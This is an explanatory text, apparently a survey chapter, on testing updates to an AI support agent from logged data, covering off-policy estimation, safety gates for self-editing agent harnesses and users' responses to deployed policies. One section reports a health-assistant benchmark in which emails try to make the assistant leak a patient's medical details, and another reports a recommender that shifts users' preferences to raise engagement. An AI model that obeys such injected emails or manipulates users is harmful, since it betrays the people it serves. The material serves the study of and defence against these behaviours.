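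Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on artificial data with a long upper tail, similar to weighted returns, allowing an error rate of 5%. Over 100,000 trials, the concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true average. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Neither the t-test nor the bootstrap has a strict guarantee, and Thomas and colleagues call procedures that use them "semi-safe".

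In a simulation where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the concentration inequality allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6% in this task, well within the permitted 5%, and never occurred in a small grid world or in an advertising task built from a large company's data. However, all three tests ran in simulators, where the environment stays the same between the log and the release. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate when the environment changes.

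The support agent's first 1,000 cases would not have been enough for this procedure. A search set of 200 would contain about 60 credits, which is below the baseline bootstrapping threshold of 100, so the baseline would stay unchanged. Even if the developer had already settled on the credit policy, the normal bound on the 800 test cases would be about −0.003. The update would pass if the developer accepts a loss of up to 0.02, but not if it has to be an improvement.

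Whether a candidate passes also depends on how it is compared with the baseline. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues required the candidate's lower bound to reach the baseline's measured performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same rule to a driving policy, using the bootstrap. On the support agent's fresh 1,000 cases, the candidate's lower bound is 0.632 and the baseline's measured rate is 0.633, so the candidate would fail. It passes the paired calculation above because a lucky run of credit cases raises both estimates, and part of that increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

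### Adding constraints beyond average performance

A test on average reward says nothing about which customers gain or what the credits cost. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised the procedure so that the user can add such requirements. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, g₁, g₂ and so on, each with its own permitted probability of failure, and the algorithm must satisfy

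P( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i

Algorithm a takes data D and returns a solution a(D). The user must be able to recognise bad behaviour, for example by marking a logged day on which it occurred, but does not need to know how often any given policy would cause it. The algorithm chooses a candidate using one part of the data and tests it against every constraint using the other part. If the candidate fails any constraint, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on a normal approximation "quasi-Seldonian" because that assumption is reasonable but strictly false.

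The insulin experiment shows that an explicit constraint can do better than a penalty in the reward. The policy set the pre-meal dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the constraint was that dangerously low blood sugar must not become more common. An ordinary learning algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

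Another experiment used entrance exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The constrained versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with a probability of about 95%.

The support agent's developer could require that the success rate for customers who write in a second language fall by no more than 0.02. About 50 of every 1,000 complaints come from such customers. With 1,000 complaints, even if credits helped these customers as much as everyone else, the lower bound on their gain would be about −0.22, and the candidate would fail the test. Passing would require data from about 520 such customers, or roughly 10,400 complaints. The developer could also cap the share of complaints that end in a credit. Checking this cap requires no data,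 because the developer sets that share. At a cap of 50%, the candidate would fail immediately.

### Why the weights explode in long conversations

When an agent makes several decisions, the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its decisions. Suppose each conversation involved several independent choices like the billing decision, with the same probabilities each time. The table shows what would happen to a log of 1,000 conversations:

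| Decisions per conversation | Largest weight | Conversations with a weight above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 310 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 96 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 30 |
| 5 | 391 | 3 |
| 10 | 153,000 | 0.008 |

With ten decisions, the developer would need about 120,000 conversations, on average, to find one that the candidate could have produced. Until then the estimate would be zero. When one arrived, its weight of 153,000 would probably dominate the average. The estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but almost every actual log gives a value far from the truth.

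Replies written word by word are worse, because the weights multiply over every token, as in the earlier example of a 200-token reply.

Restricting an update also makes it easier to test, because weighting loses much less precision when the candidate stays close to the baseline. An average over n weighted cases is about as precise as an unweighted average over n divided by the mean squared weight. By this measure, the 1,000 single-decision cases are equivalent to about 305 direct observations of the candidate. The earlier cautious update with soft limits moved only 6.7 percentage points of complaints from explanations to credits. With that update, 1,000 conversations would be equivalent to about 650 observations, even with 20 such decisions in each.

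When searching for a candidate, Thomas and colleagues divide the total of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. This doesn't help when only one conversation has a weight above zero, because the estimate is then that conversation's reward.

### Adding a model of the reward

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts the reward of each action. It starts from the model's prediction for the candidate and uses the weighted cases only to correct the model's errors:

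ρ̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ Σ π(a|xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ( rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) ]

The inner sum runs over the actions a, and q̂ is the predicted reward. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the recorded probabilities or the model's predictions are right. If the developer fits the model to the first log, the standard error of the support agent's gain falls from 0.039 to 0.022, and the lower bound rises from 0.005 to 0.032. A crude model that predicts 0.63 for every action gives almost the same precision, because much of the noise in plain weighting comes from chance variation in how many credits the log contains, and any sensible prediction removes most of that noise.

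A doubly robust estimate can be wrong if both the logged probabilities and the predictions are wrong. Suppose a prompt edit raised the baseline's real share of credits to 36%, but the log still recorded 30%. With unlimited data, plain weighting would put the candidate's success rate at 0.84, when the true rate is 0.70. A doubly robust estimate would still give 0.70 with accurate predictions, but 0.71 with the crude model.

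A comparison with the tempting policy of always escalating shows that the estimate also depends on having enough cases of each action. The lower bounds below use the normal approximation. The baseline's measured rate is 0.633.

| Method | Credit in 99% of cases: estimate | Lower bound | Always escalate: estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
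| Doubly robust | 0.702 | 0.659 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Reward model alone | 0.702 | None | 0.90 | None |
| True rate | 0.6985 | | 0.55 | |

The policy of always escalating fails the test under plain weighting because each of the ten escalated cases has a weight of 100, which makes the estimate very noisy. It passes under the doubly robust bound because the model and the correction both rely on escalations that happened to go well, and ten cases are too few for a normal approximation. The minimum of 100 cases per changed action therefore still applies. In long conversations, the doubly robust method has the same problem as plain weighting because its corrections use the same multiplied weights.

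### Learned and simulated users

A developer can avoid importance weights by training a model on logged conversations to predict the customer's next message and whether the case will stay closed. The developer runs the candidate against this simulated customer and counts the successes. Even a ten-turn conversation doesn't cause exploding weights, because the candidate makes its own choices and every simulated run has equal weight.

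Simulating conversations with a learned model introduces bias that more runs cannot remove. A model fitted to the support agent's log would predict that 90% of escalated cases stay closed, and a million simulated escalations would give about the same figure even if it were wrong. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If each predicted message had a 95% chance of being one that a real customer might send, only about 60% of ten-turn conversations would stay realistic throughout.

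Replay with simulated users uses a language model to play the customer, in place of the fitted model. Replaying old transcripts works only until the candidate first makes a different decision from the old agent. If the candidate offers a credit where the old agent explained the charge, the customer's logged reply answers a message that the candidate never sent. In a simulated replay, the developer gives the language model the original complaint and the customer's circumstances, connects the agent to a copy of the billing system with invented accounts, and runs the old and new versions on the same complaints. The developer can test any change this way, including new wording and new tools, and can include rare situations on purpose.

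The results describe simulated customers, who may be more patient or easier to persuade than real ones. If they accepted explanations 70% of the time instead of 60%, credits would appear to bring no gain, however many conversations the developer simulated. The developer can check for this by running the baseline first and comparing its simulated success rates with the logged rates of 60% for explanations and 70% for credits. The rates need to match, but a match doesn't show that simulated customers would react realistically to something the baseline never did. Simulated replay is therefore better suited to finding faults than to measuring a gain of a few percentage points.

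### Gates for harness edits

When a developer rewrites a prompt or adds a tool, the action probabilities needed to compute a weight are unavailable unless the developer estimates them. But many tasks, such as writing code that must pass tests, can be run as often as the developer likes, so recent gates run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks and compare the results.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from a common worry about agents that edit themselves in response to failures: an edit may fix those failures and break tasks that used to work. Let Z be the agent's current failure rate, and let d be the largest average change in expected reward, up or down, that the developer allows on tasks the agent used to complete. Let L be the part of the overall gain that comes from tasks the agent used to fail. The total gain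 is then at least L − (1 − Z)d, so the edit is an improvement if

L > (1 − Z) · d

If the failure rate is 20% and the allowed change is 0.05, L must exceed 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. L is already multiplied by the failure rate, so the average gain on the failed tasks must exceed 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.20. With 1,000 tasks and binary outcomes, the edit could lose up to 40 of the 800 successes, so it must fix more than 40 of the 200 failures.

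The Two-Gate rule tests both quantities on a validation set. The estimated gain on failed tasks must reach a threshold, and the estimated change on the others must stay below d. The threshold must also leave a positive margin after allowing for errors in all the estimates. These conditions keep the probability of accepting an edit that brings no improvement at or below a preset limit. The proof assumes that the update does not change which tasks users bring.

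The rule counts every change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss, even when it is a gain, so it can reject good edits. In the support agent example, if all disputed charges count as the same task, the credit policy raises the expected success rate by 0.069 for everyone. The failure rate is 0.367, so L is 0.367 × 0.069 = 0.025. The change on previously successful tasks is also 0.069, so the condition requires L to exceed 0.633 × 0.069 = 0.044. The rule therefore rejects an edit that helps every customer equally, and it would do so whenever the agent fails less than half the time.

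Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, which subtracts only measured losses. It would accept the credit policy, given enough data. It also avoids a ceiling in the Two-Gate rule, which cannot accept any improvement once the agent's expected reward reaches 1 − (1 − Z)d. In the example with a 20% failure rate, this ceiling is 0.96, and estimation errors lower it further.

The experiment used DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three ways of generating edits produced 288 outputs, and a gate of this kind accepted two. The researchers then retested the candidates on 56 other tasks in each of four settings, and 26% to 39% of the outputs seemed to meet the target, depending on how the agent generated them. One rejected edit raised the overall success rate on its 56 tasks by at least 0.056, with 95% confidence. The gate had rejected it because 48 validation tasks gave too little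 evidence.

The target was loose, however. It required a contribution of 0.05 from failed tasks and allowed an average change of 0.50 on the rest, which guarantees an improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment shows how strict gates can stall progress, but it does not test the guarantee.

Many systems use simpler checks. Cai and colleagues describe one such system, Self-Harness, which accepts an edit if the score rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. If results vary from run to run, an edit with no real effect would pass about a quarter of the time by chance.

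### A gate for risky instructions

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on a personal health assistant called Kicker, describes a gate aimed at harmful behaviour. The initials stand for recursive self-improvement, although here only the assistant's written instructions change. The benchmark has 29 cases, in which, for example, an email asks the assistant to forward a patient's medical details to a stranger. The gate works in this order:

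1. Run the old and new instructions on the development cases and repeat any that fail.
2. Temporarily undo parts of the edit to find which part causes the failure.
3. Repair the instructions, at most twice, and run the cases again.
4. Adopt the result only if its highest rate of violations in any category is at most 0.1 and no higher than before, and its score for usefulness meets a set criterion. Otherwise keep the old instructions.

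Certain confirmed failures involving unauthorised disclosure block adoption even after a successful repair.

The researchers tested the gate with two deliberately risky edits on three language models. One edit encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf, and the other also pressed it to clear the inbox and share requested details. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and eight for lack of usefulness. None of the 20 attempted repairs succeeded.

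A gate that rejected everything would also have scored 21 out of 21, so the effects of the rejected edits are more useful evidence. On the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, the original instructions led to violations in 21 of 140 attacks, and adopting the two edits directly raised this to 39 and 55. The gate had almost nothing to prevent on GPT-5.6 Sol, where the edits caused at most one violation in 140 attacks.

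A separate study tested repairs written by a language model. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one repair cut the number of flagged runs from 9 of 84 to 0 and raised the number of tasks completed safely from 78 of 87 to all 87. A general rule about the owner's authority, written by hand, achieved the same results. The researchers had given the repairing model general rules about authorisation, so the study doesn't show that the system can discover such rules by itself.

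A repair found on a smaller model and transferred to Qwen3-14B reduced violations under stronger attacks from 58 of 84 to 15 of 84, so about one attack in six still succeeded. The handwritten rule it was compared with covered only passwords and verification codes, and left 56 violations.

*Safe Personal RSI* states that its "empirical admission gate supplies no statistical safety guarantee". Even zero violations in 84 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 3.5%, and these runs were not fully independent because they repeated 28 attack cases three times each. Comparing only the highest rates can also miss new failures. If the assistant already discloses private details in 8% of runs, false reports of completed work could rise from 0% to 8% without changing the maximum.

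### Harms that a gate misses

Detecting rare, severe harm takes far more test cases than most pre-release tests use. If an agent leaks bank details in one of every 10,000 conversations, a developer would need about 30,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets the 0.1% cap on catastrophic events that Qi and colleagues propose takes about 3,000 conversations without a single such event. Logs from the baseline agent don't help if only the new version causes the leak. Developers can write targeted tests for the harms they expect, but for an action as serious as releasing bank details, a fixed software check before each disclosure is safer than any test of average behaviour.

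A gate also cannot catch faults in parts of the system that it does not exercise. In a separate probe of Kicker's software, the researchers deleted one of the assistant's stored memories. With every version of the instructions, an equivalent entry reappeared after an 11-minute wait because the original conversation was still on file. In another probe, the software did not check locally whether the assistant had permission to write a draft, although the simulated email service refused the request. The researchers conclude that instructions, tool permissions and stored information need separate checks.

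A candidate can do much worse on a small group of tasks even if its average performance barely changes. Cai and colleagues show that if the average change on previously successful tasks is at most d, a group that makes up a share w of those tasks can still change by d/w on average. With d = 0.05, the success rate could fall by half for a group with a 10% share, and to zero for a group with a share of 5% or less. They describe a stricter rule that limits the average change among the worst-affected tasks, but estimating that average takes more data as the group gets smaller.

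The problem grows if the users after release differ from those in the test. Suppose credits raise the success rate for English-speaking customers by 0.08 and lower it by 0.15 for customers who write in a second language. With 5% of complaints in a second language, the average gain is about 0.069, and the policy passes the gate. If the company expands and that share grows beyond about 35%, the new policy does worse than the old one. A developer who knows the new mix in advance can reweight the test cases to match it, provided the log records each customer's language and contains enough cases in each. Reweighting cannot correct for customers who change their behaviour because of the new policy.

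## Finding out whether users respond to the agent's own behaviour

Every test so far assumes no performative response, meaning that customers behave the same way whichever policy the developer deploys. To check this, the developer has to compare what customers do under different policies, which usually takes an experiment on live customers.

### Four reasons why outcomes change

| Type of change | Example | What the log shows | Does the standard model cover it? |
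|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction within the conversation | A customer rejects an explanation and asks for a manager | The customer's reply | Yes |
| Change carried into later sessions | A customer who got a credit last month expects another | A new complaint, but often not the reason for it | Only if the situation includes the customer's history |
| Reaction to the policy | Customers hear that complaints earn credits and dispute more charges | Outcomes under one policy, with nothing to compare them to | No |
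| Outside drift | A price rise makes customers angrier | Success rates that change over time | No |

The standard model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. A customer's reaction within the conversation fits this model because the reply becomes part of the transcript.

A fixed environment M can't represent a reaction to the policy itself, because two customers with identical transcripts and histories can react differently to the same credit if one of them is used to a more generous policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) therefore replaces M with M(π), whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy π. A test on the baseline's logs estimates ρ(π, M(π_b)), the candidate's performance among customers used to the baseline, whereas the developer needs ρ(π, M(π)), its performance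 among customers used to the candidate. A larger log from the baseline doesn't help, because every customer in it is used to the baseline.

People may also change their behaviour to influence what a system does later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a lab experiment designed to detect such users, who might avoid clicking on a video they would enjoy because they don't want to see more like it. Similarly, a customer who learned that the support agent gives credits after a second message could send two messages every time, and the log would not include the reason.

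Drift from outside causes can look the same as users reacting to the agent's policy. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts changes in data by their causes and shows that a model's accuracy can fall even when the incoming cases look the same as before. Customers may therefore have changed how they react even if this month's complaints resemble last month's.

### Recording customers' history

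The developer can fit some of the changes that carry over between sessions into the standard model by including the customer's history in the situation. If the support agent's log linked each complaint to the customer's earlier ones, "third complaint, two earlier credits" would be a different situation from "first complaint". The effect of today's credit on next month's complaint would then be an ordinary transition within one long sequence of that customer's complaints.

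But the baseline's log rarely contains the histories that a new policy would make common. The baseline gives credits for 30% of complaints, so if its decisions were independent, only about 27 of every 1,000 customers making a fourth complaint would have received a credit for all three earlier ones. Under the candidate policy, about 970 would have.

History also covers only what happened between the customer and the agent, so it doesn't show that a neighbour mentioned getting a credit, or that the customer no longer trusts the company. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that a chatbot that remembers individual users changes with each user while the user changes with it, so the developer has to log the agent's memory as well as the customer's history.

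### The response in the support example

Suppose credits succeed less often as they become more common, because customers who expect credits come back for more. Their success rate is 0.70 when 30% of complaints get a credit, and it falls by 0.025 for each further ten percentage points. The candidate gives credits for 99% of complaints, so they would succeed only about 53% of the time, less often than explanations. The candidate's average would be about 0.528, roughly 0.10 below the baseline, although the estimate from the old logs was a gain of 0.069.

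The developer could measure this response by raising the share of credits to 40% and comparing their success rate with the rate at 30%. The expected drop is from 0.70 to 0.675. To make it three times as large as its standard error, the developer needs this many credited cases at each share:

n = 9 · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.675 · 0.325) / 0.025² ≈ 6,200

That amounts to about 20,700 complaints at the 30% share and 15,500 at the 40% share.

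The average success rate would not reveal the response. Moving ten percentage points of complaints from explanations to credits gains 0.10 × 0.075 = 0.0075, but the lower success rate on the original 30 points loses 0.30 × 0.025 = 0.0075. The average therefore stays at 0.6295, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that extra credits made no difference. The developer can detect the response by comparing the success rate of the same action at both shares.

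Even a clear result when the share of credits is 40% is weak evidence about what would happen at 99%. The measured slope would be 0.025 per ten points, with a standard error of about 0.008, so extending it by 69 points predicts a success rate of 0.53 for credits, give or take 0.06. This prediction also assumes a straight line, but customers might hardly react until credits become almost automatic. The developer should raise the share in steps and measure the slope again at each one.

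### Why a small trial on individual customers misses the response

Companies often test a new version by giving it to a random 1% of users. If the developer does this with the candidate, the share of all complaints that get a credit rises only from 30% to 30.7%, so the agent's general reputation barely changes. The table shows what the developer would measure as the candidate reached more customers, assuming that everyone reacts to the overall share of credits:

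| Customers on the new policy | Complaints that get a credit | New policy | Old policy | Measured gain | Average over all customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7% | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.068 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 36.9% | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.057 | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.5% | 0.613 | 0.604 | 0.009 | 0.608 |
| 95% | 95.6% | 0.536 | 0.580 | −0.044 | 0.538 |

When half the customers are on the new policy, it still looks slightly better than the old one, but customers overall are already doing worse than before the trial. Customers still on the old policy have also heard that complaints earn credits, so comparing the two groups leaves out most of the damage.

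The usual analysis of such trials assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the version they get. In *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a LinkedIn experiment in which the measured effect shrank as more users received the new treatment. They suggest that the users were competing with one another, so a change that helped one hurt the others.

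Their test for such effects uses two stages of a trial and needs some idea of who influences whom:

1. Pick at random some customers whose version did not change between the two stages.
2. For each, record how the outcome changed and how many related customers, such as people in the same town, moved to the new version.
3. Measure how strongly the two go together.
4. Shuffle the versions of all the other customers many times and repeat the measurement. If the real link is stronger than nearly all the shuffled ones, customers are affecting one another.

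The test's false positive rate stays within its stated limit even if the developer guesses the wrong connections, but a bad guess makes the test likely to miss a real effect. It would also miss a response to national press coverage, because everyone would have the same exposure and shuffling would change nothing. For that case, the developer can check whether the measured gain shrinks between stages, as in the table. Han and colleagues formalise this check too, but it relies on an extra assumption about how outcomes change over time, because the gain would also shrink if credits became less effective for some outside reason during the trial.

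### Tests that separate the explanations

The easiest test is to compare the success of the same action across agent versions, because the logs may already hold the data. If credits succeeded 70% of the time under one version and 67.5% under the next, customers may have responded to the agent's behaviour. The comparison is only fair if both versions gave credits in the same kinds of case, with similar amounts and wording. The developer can also consider other explanations for the drop. A price rise would probably lower the success of both actions, so a lower success rate for credits alone suggests that customers responded to the agent. It doesn't prove this, because a competitor's generous refund offer could also make credits less satisfying.

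Running the versions at the same time removes most outside drift from the comparison. A long-run holdout does this by keeping a random group of customers, for example 5%, on the old version for several months. To measure what customers have learned, the developer can then give both groups the old version for a short period, so that any remaining difference comes from what they experienced before. This picks up expectations that individual customers carry from one session to the next, but it misses the effect of the agent's reputation, which affects the holdout customers too.

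Holdouts also need a lot of data. Detecting a drop of 0.025 at three standard errors, with a 5% holdout and 30% credits, would take about 210,000 complaints in the comparison period. Halving the number of holdout customers would roughly double that.

To measure a response to reputation, the developer has to randomise whole regions, or whole organisations if the customers are businesses, so that everyone in a region gets the same policy and a reputation can form there. Suppose ten regions stay at 30% credits and ten move to 40%. If success rates for credits normally differ between regions by about 0.02, the 6,200 credited cases per share are no longer enough. The expected drop would be only about two standard errors, and more cases from the same 20 regions could raise it to at most 2.8 standard errors.

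Using more regions would help. The developer can also compare each region with its own past, which removes lasting differences between regions. This takes about 12,200 credited cases per group in each period, but the logs may already cover the earlier period. Regional tests still understate the response if news of the credits spreads between regions.

Users may also take time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) argues that users of platforms such as chatbots adapt gradually, and models an environment that depends on both the deployed policy and the environment's previous state. Suppose that each month customers complete 30% of the remaining adjustment to a 40% share. After one month, the success rate of credits would have fallen by only 0.0075, and detecting that drop would take about 68,000 credited cases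 at each share. After six months, it would have fallen by 0.022, and about 7,900 cases at each share would be enough.

Alternating policies can help separate users' responses to the agent from drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors detect a change but not its cause. Their method divides incoming cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If the predictions influence the future, the number of similar cases arriving later should change with the swaps. For the support agent, the developer could alternate between 30% and 40% credits in different regions and count new disputes.

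Counting disputes shows increases that the success rate does not. If complaints rose from 1,000 to 1,200 a month and the success rate stayed at 0.63, the number of reopened cases would still rise from about 370 to 445.

In simulations, the method detected responses more often when each prediction stayed in place for longer. When the predictions had no influence, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the test's threshold was 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but a developer would want stronger evidence before concluding that the agent caused a drop in performance. Swapping back also works poorly if customers remember, since people who have learned to expect credits won't forget as soon as the share drops.

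### Do people change as they use AI assistants?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that they do, at least in what they feel and disclose. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, recruited people to ask a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to an ordinary model, a model that remembered earlier sessions, or a model that had their answers to an initial survey. The 992 people in the analysis rated the model as closer, more competent and more useful with each session, whichever version they used:

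| Measure | Average change per session | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the model | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Taking its advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Pieces of personal information shared | +0.16 | 0.13 |

These changes are small, and everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the increase could come from answering the same questions every day. But they show why a developer should not compare long-term users' ratings of a new version with new users' ratings of an old one.

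The study also shows how a one-day test can mislead. After the first session, participants with the survey-based model scored 0.39 points lower than those with the ordinary model on how often they reported taking its advice. The gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. The group whose model had a memory showed a similar gap on the first day, before the model had anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions given to the personalised models may explain it. They also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than a tool but did not change their emotional health.

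Users' feedback also changes over time. In a 14-day trial of a companion agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that the length of users' opening messages fell by 3.4% a day, or about 36% over the two weeks. Their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. A developer who released an update between the two weeks could wrongly attribute this rise to the update, and the shorter messages would give the agent less context for choosing its next action.

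Studies of natural use give a more mixed picture. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from 300 volunteers, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Over the whole period, people followed about 43% of the suggestions the model made. But the model changed during this time, and if newer versions made more suggestions, the share of conversations would rise even if users were no more compliant. The volunteers were also heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each.

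The best evidence against large changes is *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed about 12,000 new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Changes across all users were about three times as large, mostly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. A developer who sees users' behaviour change after an update should therefore check whether the same users changed or new ones arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that averages could hide users who changed in opposite directions, and they did not measure trust or expectations.

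Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, also found strong habits in about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users. Most people settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions, though they kept bringing new kinds of task. But when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed much more than it had varied across their last sessions with the old model. This is the closest of these findings to an agent update, because people changed how they wrote when the version changed. However, these users chose when to switch, so a new project could have prompted both the switch and the new phrasing.

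None of this measures how customers respond when an agent becomes more generous. Customers with a billing complaint may contact the agent only once or twice a year, so they have few chances to form habits with it. Their reaction to its reputation may matter more, but no study described here tested that.

### Predicting responses from old logs

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied the same problem in recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that choosing a recommender also means choosing how its users' preferences will develop. It proposes estimating these shifts before release. The developer trains a model on past interactions to infer each user's changing preferences from their choices, and can then simulate how the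 same users would change under a new recommender.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They trained the model on 7,500 sequences of ten choices each, collected under a mixture of recommenders. It predicted preferences almost as well as a method given the exact rules by which the simulated users changed, and it correctly predicted how preferences would change under random recommendations.

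They then compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The long-term recommender achieved more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), but its recommendations scored lower against users' initial preferences (−0.08 against 1.99) because it had drawn users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalising it for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from where their preferences would have drifted with random recommendations, raised its score on initial preferences to 6.21 and cut its engagement to 5.28.

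Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation to contain this incentive, so it doesn't show how often real recommenders behave this way. The learned model also overrated the long-term recommender when they trained it inside that model without the penalty, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was close, at 15.15 against a true score of 15.52. The model ranked the policies correctly, but it was least accurate for the one that moved users furthest.

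A developer could try the same approach with the support agent's logs if the logs linked each customer's complaints and came from several policies that differed in how often they gave credits. It might predict how a customer's expectations change after repeated credits. It would not predict customers' reactions to the agent's reputation unless the logs also recorded how common credits were when each customer complained.

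## Which guarantees hold when users respond

Suppose the developer skips the experiments on customers' responses and releases the support agent's candidate policy to everyone, expecting the gain of about seven percentage points estimated from the baseline's logs. Once customers have adjusted to getting credits for 99% of complaints, credits succeed 52.75% of the time and the agent averages 0.528, compared with 0.6295 for the baseline.

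The next round of updating cannot repair the damage. A new log of 1,000 complaints would contain 990 credits and ten escalations, and about 522 of the credited complaints would stay closed. Explanations still succeed 60% of the time, which is now more often than credits do, but the log contains none. The released policy, which is now the baseline, never explains a charge, so SPIBB's copying rule keeps explanations at zero in this round and every later one.

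Testing the old policy on the new log would also mislead the developer. Importance weighting counts each credited case 0.30/0.99 times and has no explanations to count, so it estimates the old policy's success rate at about 0.16. The real rate would be 0.578 on the day the developer restored the old policy, and 0.6295 once customers had adjusted back.

Keeping explanations at 5% avoids this problem but creates another. With credits at 94%, about 2,000 complaints would supply the 100 explanations that SPIBB needs. Because explanations would succeed more often than credits, SPIBB would then switch almost every complaint to an explanation. If the developer kept credits at 5%, and the same straight-line response held at low shares, credits would succeed 76% of the time and SPIBB would switch back. The agent would alternate between averages of 0.543 and 0.608, both below the original baseline.

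### Small steps towards a worse policy

A more careful developer might raise the share of credits by ten points at a time, wait for customers to adjust, and continue as long as credits beat explanations in the newest log. The table compares the gain that each log predicts with what happens:

| Share of credits | Credits' success rate in the log | Predicted gain from the step | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
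| 30% to 40% | 0.700 | +0.0100 | 0.0000 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.675 | +0.0075 | −0.0050 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.650 | +0.0050 | −0.0100 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.625 | +0.0025 | −0.0150 |
| All four steps | | +0.0250 | −0.0300 |

At a 70% share, credits and explanations succeed equally often, so retraining on the data this policy produces would leave it unchanged, which makes it performatively stable. Its average success rate is 0.5995, the same as if the agent gave no credits.

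The performatively optimal policy, which performs best once users' response to it is counted, gives credits in 35% of cases and averages 0.6301. The baseline was already within 0.0006 of that average. Raising the share of credits helps the customers who would otherwise have received an explanation but makes every other credit less effective, and a comparison within one log leaves out this second effect.

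### The assumption that failed

As designed, the original test measured the candidate's performance among customers used to the baseline, but after release the candidate serves customers used to generous credits.

SPIBB, the held-out test and the Two-Gate rule all assume that a release does not change users' behaviour. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that breaking a theorem's assumptions voids its certificate, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, moving from 30% to 35% credits would have broken this assumption and still helped slightly, but the developer could not have known that from the baseline's logs.

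### Performative prediction

The general theory of such responses began with models that make predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a higher interest rate because of it, and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it induces:

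PR(θ) = E[ loss(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model minimises this quantity. Ordinary retraining instead takes data from the current model, finds the parameters with the lowest loss on that data, deploys them and repeats. A model that this process leaves unchanged is performatively stable.

For example, the two differ when a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + 0.1X + 0.2θX, where X is 1 or −1, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The stable choice is θ = 0.125, since the predicted and true probabilities for X = 1 are then both 0.625. The choice with the lowest squared error is θ = 0.167. For X = 1, it predicts 0.667 when the true probability is 0.633, but the stronger prediction also moves the true probability further from 1/2. This makes the coin easier to predict, which lowers the squared error by more than the mismatch raises it.

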